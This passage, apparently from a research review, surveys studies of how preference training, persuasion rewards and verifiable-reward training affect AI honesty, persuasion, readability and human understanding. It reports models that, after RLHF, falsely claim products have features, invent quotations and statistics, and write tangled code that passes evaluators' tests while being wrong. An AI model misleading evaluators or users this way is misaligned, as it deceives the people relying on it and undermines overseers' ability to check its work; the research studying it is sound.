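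The same pressure can change which facts a model asserts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a shopping assistant in 3,600 scenarios where a user wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or was inconclusive. The study compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

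When the information didn't show whether the product had the feature, the original model acknowledged this in 62% of its answers and claimed that the product had the feature in 21%. After RLHF, those figures were 10% and 84.5%. When the information showed that the feature was missing, false claims that it was present rose from 12% to 68%. Answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that the model could still tell the cases apart, but that its claims had become less closely tied to that information. The model was small, and honest answers often disappoint customers in this setting, so the size of the change may differ in general assistants. The equations predict a change in this direction when users can reward a claim but cannot check it.

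### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen and colleagues tested whether preference training can make people worse at spotting errors. They compared a model before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) by choosing one of two possible answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage but did not have time to read it all closely. In the programming task, the model wrote solutions to difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on their own test cases. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators earned more for correct judgements. They did not know which version of the model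 had produced an answer.

For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. One was a general model trained on users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and the other was a task-specific model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming task had too little data for a reward model, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

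| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Mistaken judgements, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase cannot come from a change in which questions the model failed. The evaluators did not try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540).

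The evaluators' comments and the model's answers suggest how this happened. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but before RLHF the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and the invented quotations fit the claim. One evaluator said they agreed with an answer because of statistics that the model had invented.

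After RLHF, the programs became harder to read. Wrong programs had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, which let a reader check code piece by piece. Evaluators therefore relied more on running tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its evaluator rejected it because the clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

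Wen and colleagues also trained models with an accurate reward, given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. This removed much of the incentive to mislead. Accuracy rose, and evaluators on a subset of 160 questions accepted wrong answers much less often than after training with the flawed rewards. In the programming task, evaluators' confidence also better matched whether the programs were correct. But in the reading task, the arguments remained unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves unsure, because the reward depended only on the choice of answer and gave the models no incentive to explain it well.

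The experiment measured error detection, which is only part of comprehension. An evaluator could learn much about a story and still pick the wrong answer, or reject a program after one failed test without understanding it. Nobody asked the evaluators to explain the story or modify the code.

### A challenge to the experiment

Wen and colleagues present their training as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the reading task, neither reward model saw the passage, so neither could check an argument against it. The model being trained saw only about the first 480 tokens. Using another language model as the judge, they estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question, so for those passages the model being trained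 could do little except guess and make the guess sound good.

They reran the training with the general reward after giving both models the full passage, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 and asking for the argument before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (an appendix gives 36% and 70%), while the original model had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. In a further run they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. The newer model could then learn almost nothing about which answers were right. Its accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, whereas accuracy had fallen in their rerun of the original setup.

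The challenge from Chandna and colleagues also has limits. They retrained only one of the three setups, with a single run at a time on a tight budget, and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The faults they found in the programming task were milder: the training truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but question how far this experiment shows that incentive affecting models in ordinary training.

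Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out by design, because people who judge answers in a hurry can't check long documents either. The disagreement is therefore about how often real training resembles this case. In the equations, the score gap for correctness is zero when the reward model isn't given the passage, so training acts only on how convincing the argument sounds. The human results are good evidence of what happens under that condition, but weak evidence of how much ordinary preference training misleads people when the reward model has the information it needs.

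### Training aimed at persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of rewarding persuasion itself. Unlike in ordinary preference training, the reward model predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion and ignored whether people liked the reply. The study shows what such a reward favours, but it cannot show how persuasive RLHF makes an assistant.

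Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would persuade most.

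In open models with no other training for persuasion, this selection moved opinions by a further 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. This made a model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Training models instead to copy the most persuasive earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but did not measurably change persuasion. In commercial models, which had already had extensive post-training, selection by the reward model added only about 0.6 points of persuasion.

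The difference was larger between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which differed only in OpenAI's own post-training. The newer version moved opinions by 3.50 points more, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. This comparison is closer to everyday training, but OpenAI's methods are not public, so we can't tell from it whether preference ratings caused either change.

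Persuasive models mostly worked by making many claims. Models told to use facts and evidence were more persuasive than models told to tell stories or appeal to moral values, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use invented information, one model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The loss of accuracy therefore looks more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason the models persuaded people.

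*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points. It would also make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. In a nine-minute conversation, that leaves a reader about 25 seconds to read, judge and reply to each claim. The experiments measured how far people's opinions moved, but not whether they could afterwards explain the argument or identify its false claims.

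## Studies that measured both how users liked AI explanations and what they understood

Some researchers have shown people text written by a language model, collected their ratings or confidence scores, and given them tasks with right answers. In most of these studies, the ratings poorly predicted how well people did on the tasks. In a few, people preferred the explanations that helped them most. Comparing the two groups of studies suggests when ratings are useful.

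### Medical summaries with similar ratings and different scores

Many publishers require medical researchers to supply a plain-language summary of their study for readers without medical training. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can write these summaries, using 50 scientific abstracts that already had one written by a human. Models wrote six more summaries of each abstract, each from a different prompt. Four of the prompts each stressed one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the abstract), a fifth stressed all four, and a sixth stressed nothing in particular.

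The team recruited 150 readers in the United States, none with medical training, through an online marketplace for small jobs. The readers rated summaries on five scales and answered multiple-choice questions that were the same for every version of a summary. They also wrote down what they could recall.

Readers rated the human and machine summaries similarly. No machine version scored significantly higher than the human summaries on any scale, and the only significantly lower score was for background, in the versions written to be informative. But readers of the human summaries answered significantly more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Recall, the other objective measure, did not differ significantly.

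Other common ways of judging a text would also have missed the difference. Three standard readability formulas scored every machine version as easier to read than the human one. Of ten automated quality measures, only one, which is based on answering questions about the text, significantly predicted readers' test scores. This limitation also applies to earlier evidence in favour of machine-written summaries. *ReLay* (2026) cites research in which they matched, and occasionally beat, human ones on readability, informativeness and adherence to guidelines, none of which tests what readers understood.

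When readers gave a summary higher marks on any of the five scales, they also tended to do better on its questions. This is compatible with the main result, because someone who follows a particular summary well may rate it highly and answer more of its questions correctly, while readers as a group still fail to notice that the machine summaries teach them less.

The comparison between human and machine summaries used all 1,346 complete responses, although only 459 passed a check that excluded people who failed an attention question or finished unusually fast or slowly. Careless answers usually make a real difference harder to detect rather than create a false one, so it may be a bigger limitation that the models worked only from the abstract. If the human writers knew the study itself, they could add background that the models didn't have, and the result would partly reflect that difference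 in knowledge.

### Reasoning shown beside an answer

Many chat assistants now display some of the reasoning a model generates before answering, and companies present this as transparency. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing this reasoning helps people solve problems. They gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with an AI chat window alongside. Participants had to consult the AI at least once per problem but chose their own answers.

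One group saw only the AI's answer. Another saw the answer with a short summary of the AI's reasoning. The third saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The team chose the problems so that the AI got five out of ten right, which meant that copying it every time would earn half marks.

| | Answer only | Summary of reasoning | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
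| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting and exciting it was to use (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

People who saw a summary trusted the AI more and found it more interesting than people who saw only the answer, but they did not solve more problems. This comparison is the best controlled in the study because GPT-5 wrote the text for both groups.

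People who saw the full reasoning solved fewer problems than either other group and still thought they had solved about eight. Long reasoning may well confuse people, but this experiment can't separate the effect of its length from the effects of other differences between the groups. GPT-5 does not expose its full reasoning, so the team used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. The two models had equal scores on the chosen problems, but they may write differently and make different mistakes. The button was another difference.

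In all three groups, people's estimates of their own scores were almost unrelated to the scores they got (correlations of about 0.1). Those who found the AI more interesting and exciting overestimated themselves more, even with trust held constant. This fits the research on fluency, in which students mistook a smooth lecture for an effective one. But trust and interest were correlated at 0.65 in this sample, so the analysis can't fully separate their effects.

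Asking people how careful they had been did not identify those who judged their own scores accurately either. Participants who reported in a questionnaire that they did more to plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking while using AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18).

### Arguments for and against the answer

Sometimes readers can't work out an answer themselves and can only decide whether to believe it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recreated this situation with problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough science and mathematics to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

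Five groups of 25 people saw the AI's answers. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw either the AI's full reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation arguing both for and against it. After each problem, people also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall | Explanations rated helpful |
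|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

People rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, but it was the only explanation that led them to accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation. They accepted the fewest wrong answers with the two-sided explanation. People were as accurate overall with full reasoning as with the two-sided explanation, but they rated full reasoning helpful least often. Training a model on these helpfulness ratings would therefore favour the one-sided argument.

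The ratings could also mislead within a single type of explanation. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer more often than when they found it unhelpful (87% against 36% of the time) but judged correctly less often (56% against 67%). With two-sided explanations, however, people judged correctly more often when they found the explanation helpful (64% against 51%).

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest when people saw no explanation (47.3%) and lowest when they saw a two-sided one (40.9%). People who saw a summary of the reasoning also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusions, which are that reasoning and one-sided explanations increase false trust and that only the two-sided explanation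 improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Readers accepted wrong answers about seven percentage points less often with the two-sided explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could easily produce gaps of up to about 14 points, even if every judgement were independent. The main results include no significance tests. Two-sided explanations are promising because they give readers a reason to doubt the answer, which one-sided arguments leave out, but they need a much larger trial.

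### Following advice more often without deciding better

Other experiments measured how often people follow an AI's advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some got no explanation for the prediction, and others got a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one. After each of the 20 cases, participants learned whether they had been right.

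People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than without one (p = 0.03), but the explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44). In a follow-up analysis, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations did not win more agreement than neutral ones, perhaps because people found them overdone. The task limited how much any explanation could help, since GPT-4o had only the facts participants could already see in the table.

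Marusich and colleagues also cite an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they read its explanations.

A field experiment found a similar pattern among people doing a real job. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects on social problems, needed to screen 48 entries to one on health equity. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues recruited 72 experts and 156 other screeners to decide which entries should advance. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no AI, pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale.

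Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry when they had AI advice, with or without a rationale. The rationale made no difference when the AI recommended rejection on factual criteria. When the criteria were a matter of judgement, and screeners had less to check a rationale against, they followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with one. Experts were no more resistant than other screeners.

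It is less clear whether the decisions were better, because the result changed between versions of the paper. In the August 2025 abstract, reproduced by Ethical Psychology (2025), AI recommendations led to better decisions than unaided screening, with or without rationales. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the 2026 version found an improvement only for recommendations without a rationale. With rationales, screeners rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. In both versions, rationales increased compliance but did not lead to better decisions than recommendations alone. However, decision quality was measured against another group's opinion, and compliance shows how much a rationale influenced screeners, not whether they liked it or understood the entry.

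A further example may be a study in *Nature Medicine* that asked primary care doctors and lay people to diagnose skin lesions from images with various kinds of AI help. Adding an explanation could do more harm than good in some situations, according to DHInsights (2026).

### Numbers turned into prose

Language models can also explain the output of other software, and two studies of this reached opposite conclusions. Both used SHAP, a method that calculates how much each input raised or lowered a program's prediction. The resulting list of numbers is hard to read without statistical training, so researchers have asked language models to turn it into a short narrative.

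Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, studied explanations of weekly forecasts of one French household's electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations, using a method that had scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 on qualities such as coherence and comprehensibility in the team's earlier work. The same two models also stood in for human readers. These simulated readers always had the raw data and usually had the SHAP values.

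| Task for the simulated reader | Correct without the explanation | Correct with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the forecast would change with different inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error for a new week after five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

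Only the last difference is too large to attribute to chance. For that task, the researchers altered the household's past consumption so that it was implausibly low in cold weeks and high in warm ones, then ran the forecasting program again. The explanations described the resulting figures as if they made sense, and readers caught half as many bad forecasts. For the other tasks, the study had only 60 weeks of data, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

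Lukassen and colleagues also gave some readers an explanation written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.90 with the wrong one and 3.95 with the right one. They infer that confidence rose because text was present, whatever its content. The differences are small, and the rise with the wrong explanation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

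By contrast, when Martens and colleagues tested their XAIStories system on people in 2025, the more convincing explanations were also the ones people understood better. Marusich and colleagues report that general readers found the system's narratives more convincing than the technical explanations alone in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the prediction to be different. Readers who got narratives in place of SHAP output also tended to do much better on objective questions about how the AI had reached its prediction.

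The difference in design probably explains much of the disagreement. Martens and colleagues replaced numbers that most people cannot interpret with prose that they can, while Lukassen and colleagues added prose to numbers their readers could already interpret. The studies also measured different outcomes. Someone can learn from a narrative which inputs drove a prediction and still be unable to tell whether the prediction is wrong. The narratives in XAIStories did not change how often people's own decisions agreed with the AI's, so understanding the program better did not simply make people defer to it.

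### Explanations that people liked and could use

Ratings and performance also rose together when people needed explanations to navigate. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), a computational model sorted explanations into good, medium and bad by how much they should help a listener who knew only part of a map. People rated the good ones most helpful and the bad ones least helpful by a wide margin. They also took shorter routes in a navigation task when the explanations were better.

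This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use ratings, but the conditions were favourable. The directions differed greatly in how much useful information they gave, as did the complete and circular explanations in the jargon experiments, and a person can easily imagine following directions.

Simplified medical documents also give some support. *AI summaries clarify lung screening results*, a trade press report, says that simpler summaries of lung-screening results improved comprehension. Some readers still misidentified the next step when a result called for action, and many asked for clearer guidance on what to do and how urgently. Cheng (2026), in *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries*, describes benefits from plain-language versions of hospital discharge notes, especially for patients with limited health literacy, though some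 of these benefits were self-reported.

These findings are compatible with Guo and colleagues' result. A machine-written summary can be much easier to understand than a document written for doctors, even if readers learn less from it than from a good human-written summary. Whether it looks like a success depends on which of the two it is compared with.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a larger effect. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions that asked them to evaluate trust, with and without a language model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%. However, the sample was small, and an explanation that argues for a conclusion also reveals it. Volunteers could have improved their scores by adopting the model's answers, without learning how to evaluate trust themselves.

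The same ambiguity affects any test that people take while the AI is still helping them. Removing the AI first makes for a stronger test, as Shymanski and colleagues did in the Social Security experiment. Results from education research are mixed. Fernandes and colleagues cite Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI can harm learning* for the concern that AI help can improve short-term performance while undermining learning, but Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that an AI tutor increased learning.

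### Why some explanations helped

The AI's own accuracy can make an explanation look more useful than it is. Suppose that an explanation leads people to accept 10 more of every 100 right answers and 10 more of every 100 wrong ones. Its readers have become more trusting but no better at telling right from wrong. The effect on their accuracy is

change in accuracy = 10 × (share of AI answers that are right) − 10 × (share that are wrong)

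If the AI is right half the time, as in the experiments by Palod and colleagues and Fernandes and colleagues, the gains and losses cancel out. If it is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by 8 percentage points. A study with a very accurate AI can therefore report better decisions even if users only deferred to the AI more. To rule this out, researchers need to report separately how often users accepted right and wrong answers.

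The explanations with the clearest benefits gave people something they lacked and could use, such as directions, a reusable rule about when to retire, or readable prose in place of a table of numbers. The ones that failed mostly justified an answer already on the screen. To do better than the AI in that situation, a reader has to spot its mistakes, but a model that justifies whatever answer it gave will also produce a plausible case for its wrong answers. The two-sided explanation avoids this problem in principle because it includes the objections to the answer.

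How readers used an explanation also mattered, although the evidence is weaker. In the LSAT experiment, 21% of those who saw the full reasoning said they worked out their own answer before comparing it with the AI's, compared with 29% of those who saw a summary. The full-reasoning group was more likely to report relying mainly on the AI (35%, compared with 28% of the summary group). At MIT Solve, screeners who clicked more on the AI's factual grounds for rejection overruled the AI more often, particularly when it gave a rationale. People who already disagreed may have clicked more to find support, so this doesn't show that closer reading caused the disagreement.

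Fernandes and colleagues suggest asking users for their own view while the model is still working. Giving them time to form one may not be enough. In the study's full-reasoning condition, a button gave people a chance to settle on an answer before seeing the AI's, and that group did worst.

### The missing comparison with preference training

These studies show that the gap between ratings and performance exists in text from current kinds of language model, but most can't show that preference training caused it, because the researchers varied what people saw, not how developers had trained the model. Palod and colleagues suspect that RLHF makes explanations too persuasive, but they did not compare models trained with and without it. The gap also appears with human lecturers, so some of it would probably remain even if developers dropped preference training.

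Comparing existing models does not settle the question. The electricity study used GPT-4o, whose training emphasized RLHF more, and DeepSeek-R1, whose training emphasized reasoning more, but Lukassen and colleagues note that the models also differ in design and size. Wen and colleagues came closer by testing people on the same model before and after RLHF, but they measured whether people could detect wrong answers. A similar experiment on comprehension would give readers equally accurate explanations from one model before and after RLHF, then test them without letting them look back at the explanations.

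## Why models trained on checkable answers can become harder to read

In preference training, a person sees each answer and can mark it down for being hard to follow. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no such rater, so a correct solution isn't marked down for being unclear. Recent models have had a great deal of this training, and many users complain that the models' writing has become harder to understand. Claude's version of the style is nicknamed "Claudish". The evidence linking the training to the complaints is new and mostly indirect.

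### A reward with no reader

Suppose a model can solve a problem with either a clear explanation or dense shorthand. Both reach the right answer, so both earn a reward of 1. By the equation for the trained model, training multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, so the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change.

In theory, RLVR neither encourages nor discourages clear writing, so a model's style can shift for other reasons. It can shift by chance, because training reinforces whatever wording happened to accompany the successful attempts. It can also shift under pressure that developers add for another purpose, such as a small penalty for each token to save computing time.

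An early example is R1-Zero, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it with automatically checked rewards, without first training it to imitate readable solutions. R1-Zero learned to solve hard mathematics problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes mixed languages. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek started with a set of readable worked examples and added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly lowered performance but kept it because people found the result easier to read. The fix was narrow, since reasoning written entirely in English can still leave out steps a reader needs.

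### Features that slow readers down

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for similar problems in the text that current models show to users. They collected writing from 14 models in September and October 2026. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models from Anthropic, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, GLM-5 from Z.ai and Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI. The other five were small open models: two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and three of Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI.

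The models wrote in three settings. In chat, 12 of them held a conversation on each of ten everyday topics, such as learning the guitar at 40 or getting a first dog. In coding, the nine larger models looked for bugs in five public software projects and answered the owner's questions about the fixes. All 14 wrote persuasive essays on seven school assignments, for a total of 980. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user in the chat and coding sessions. The analysis covered only the model's final reply in each turn, so it left out any private reasoning.

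Clark and colleagues then counted features that earlier research on reading had linked to difficulty.

| Feature | Example from a model | Why it can slow a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "leave the job you hate" | No linking word signals that a new clause has begun. |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader may take the word for a noun and have to start again. |
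| Lifeless subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The subject and verb don't fit together at first reading. |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together. |
| Related words far apart | "A cat who can always get up and away is a much calmer cat" | The reader has to hold "cat" in memory until "is". |
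| Pair of words that never occurs in a large sample of human text | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | Readers take longer over words they can't predict. |
| Words that are hard to predict from the two before them | "not really a gear trap" | The same. |

Programmers call a failing test "red", so the sixth example means that every new test failed on the old code. This is useful to the project's owner, who wants to know whether the tests detect the bug. Claude Opus 5 used the phrase four times in one conversation.

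People use all of these features, and they aren't mistakes. The question is whether models use them more often than people do or than the content requires.

### Comparisons with people and with paraphrases

Clark and colleagues compared the models' chat with film and television subtitles, their coding responses with posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and their essays with 2,934 highly marked essays by American school students. Compared with people, all nine larger models more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs that normally describe living things, and they used more rare word sequences. In conversation, most also put related words further apart, strung more nouns together and wrote more object relative clauses without "that".

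The first of those results is narrower than it sounds. The team did not count lifeless subjects in the subtitles or the Stack Exchange posts, and it used those texts to define which word sequences were rare, so the direct comparison with people on both features rests on the student essays. The students were in grades 6 to 12, and nobody asked the models to write like them, so some of the difference may only reflect how teenagers and adults write. Subtitles are also an awkward match for a chatbot's advice about renting a home, since characters in films rarely explain such things at length.

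A second comparison doesn't need a human match. The team used a translation program to turn each sentence from English into Japanese and back, which produced roughly the same meaning in more ordinary words. If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the original model had another way to express the content and did not use it.

By this test, almost all the larger models overused rare word sequences in all three settings. The same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and object relative clauses without "that". Relative clauses with "that" became more common after translation, so the models had been leaving out the optional "that". In chat and coding, translation also reduced the number of stacked nouns and the distance between related words. In the essays, the distance stayed the same or grew slightly, and the number of stacked nouns changed significantly for only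 two models.

Translation programs tend to flatten any text, including good human prose, so a drop after the round trip does not by itself show that a model writes strangely. The comparison between models is better evidence, because text from the Llama models and the basic version of Olmo changed little after the same translation. Flattening therefore can't explain the whole effect in the larger models.

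Most of the effects were smaller in the essays than in chat and coding. Clark and colleagues suggest that long exchanges may call for more compression. The essays were also the only setting in which the model wrote from a single prompt, with no earlier conversation to refer back to.

### From Olmo to Opus 5.5

The three versions of Olmo allow a rare comparison of one model family at different stages of training. The base version is only pretrained, the Instruct version is trained to answer requests, and the Think version is trained to reason at length before it answers. The overuse of difficult features grew from base to Instruct and again from Instruct to Think. Olmo Think has only 7 billion parameters, but its results resembled those of the frontier models.

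This fits the idea that training on checkable problems makes text harder to read, but the Olmo results aren't conclusive. The versions differ in more than one way, and some of the growth occurred between base and Instruct. Because of a technical fault, Olmo Think also ran with different background instructions from the other models in chat and essays.

A newer model can also be easier to read than its predecessor. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and Clark and colleagues tested it two days later under the same protocol. They compared it with its predecessor, Opus 5, on seven measures of difficulty in three settings. Opus 5.5 scored lower in 19 of the 21 comparisons. In eight, the two models' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, which is a stricter standard than ordinary statistical significance.

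Anthropic had been aiming for clearer writing. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* that the company acknowledged users' concerns about how Opus 5 communicated. Early testers described the new model's writing as clearer and easier to follow, and an engineer at the finance company Ramp called verbose, hard-to-follow output "my biggest frustration with frontier models". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) also claims clearer writing for a cheaper model released six days later. Companies choose which testimonials to publish, and these record users' impressions of the writing. The counts of linguistic features, which are independent of Anthropic, also suggest that the writing became clearer.

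Neither kind of evidence comes from a test of understanding. Clark and colleagues measured features that slow readers in other research, but they did not time anyone reading the models' text or ask them questions about it. Some of the features they counted are probably harmless in context. Few readers will have trouble with "the job you hate", and "money market funds" is a stack of three nouns because that is what the funds are called. Other uses may confuse readers more than a count would show, such as an undefined coined label that appears in every paragraph. A direct test would be to have project owners read Opus 5's and Opus 5.5's explanations of the same bug fix, then quiz them on what the fix does.

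Clark and colleagues cite research finding that legal documents are hard to understand because of poor writing rather than specialised concepts. If the same is true of AI text, a developer could make explanations easier to understand without removing content.

### Charging a small model for every word

Clark and colleagues could not observe a company training a frontier model, so they tested one possible cause on a small one. They trained Qwen2.5, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. One description listed "he" as the person acting, "mail" as the event, "a book" as the thing mailed and "the kids" as the recipients. "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are both correct, but the second is one token longer.

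The reward for a sentence was

reward = correctness − λ × number of tokens

Correctness is 1 if a program finds that the sentence expresses the event in the right format, and 0 if not. The penalty for each token is λ. At every step, the model wrote 16 sentences for each description, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose λ is 0.1 and all 16 sentences are correct, but half are eight tokens long and half are nine. The shorter sentences get a reward of 0.2 and the longer ones 0.1, so the average is 0.15. Training therefore favours the shorter sentences, although the longer ones are just as correct and the instructions never asked for brevity.

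The training material contained four such choices. One was the order of "the kids" and "a book". Two others were whether to include "that" in "the book that the professor wrote" and in "knew that the answer was wrong". The fourth was a control, between "picked up the book" and "picked the book up", which are the same length. The team ran the training 24 times, with four values of λ, with and without the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, and with three random starting points for each combination.

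Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty, 0.01 per token, made the model use the short version almost every time. For the two constructions with an optional "that", it used the short version more than 98% of the time at every length penalty. People use both versions, and are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which is when a reader most needs the signal.

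With no charge and no KL penalty, the model ended up using the short version anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the random starting point. Theory allows this drift because both versions earned the same reward and nothing held the model to its original habits.

The KL penalty slowed the change. The equation from preference training shows by how much, at the mathematical optimum:

new odds of the short version = original odds × exp(λ × tokens saved / β)

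The team set β, the penalty for drifting, at 0.04. If the two versions start out equally likely and differ by one token, a length penalty of 0.01 per token raises the share of the short version from 50% to 56%. A penalty of 0.03 raises it to 68%, and 0.1 raises it to 92%. The effect also grows with the number of tokens saved. At 0.01 per token, a rewording that saves ten tokens would go from 50% to 92%, so a penalty that barely affects the use of the word "that" could still change how a model builds whole sentences. When β is zero, the equation has no solution, and the shift stops only when training ends.

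The new habit spread a little beyond the constructions used in training. The model started to drop "that" after "sure" and "so", which is close to what it had practised. The researchers also tested four unrelated choices. Only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only without the KL penalty. The model already wrote "all the cookies" rather than "all of the cookies" nearly every time, so it had little room to change. It became no more likely to shorten "in order to" to "to", or to replace a passive sentence with a shorter active one. Those two changes would nearly always have saved at least two tokens, while each of the habits it did learn saved only one. The model seems to have learned a few specific habits rather than a general tendency to write briefly.

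The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without anyone intending it. It doesn't show a model becoming hard to understand, because every short version in the study is normal English. The outputs were also single sentences from a model far smaller than the ones users complain about.

### An explanation from inside Anthropic

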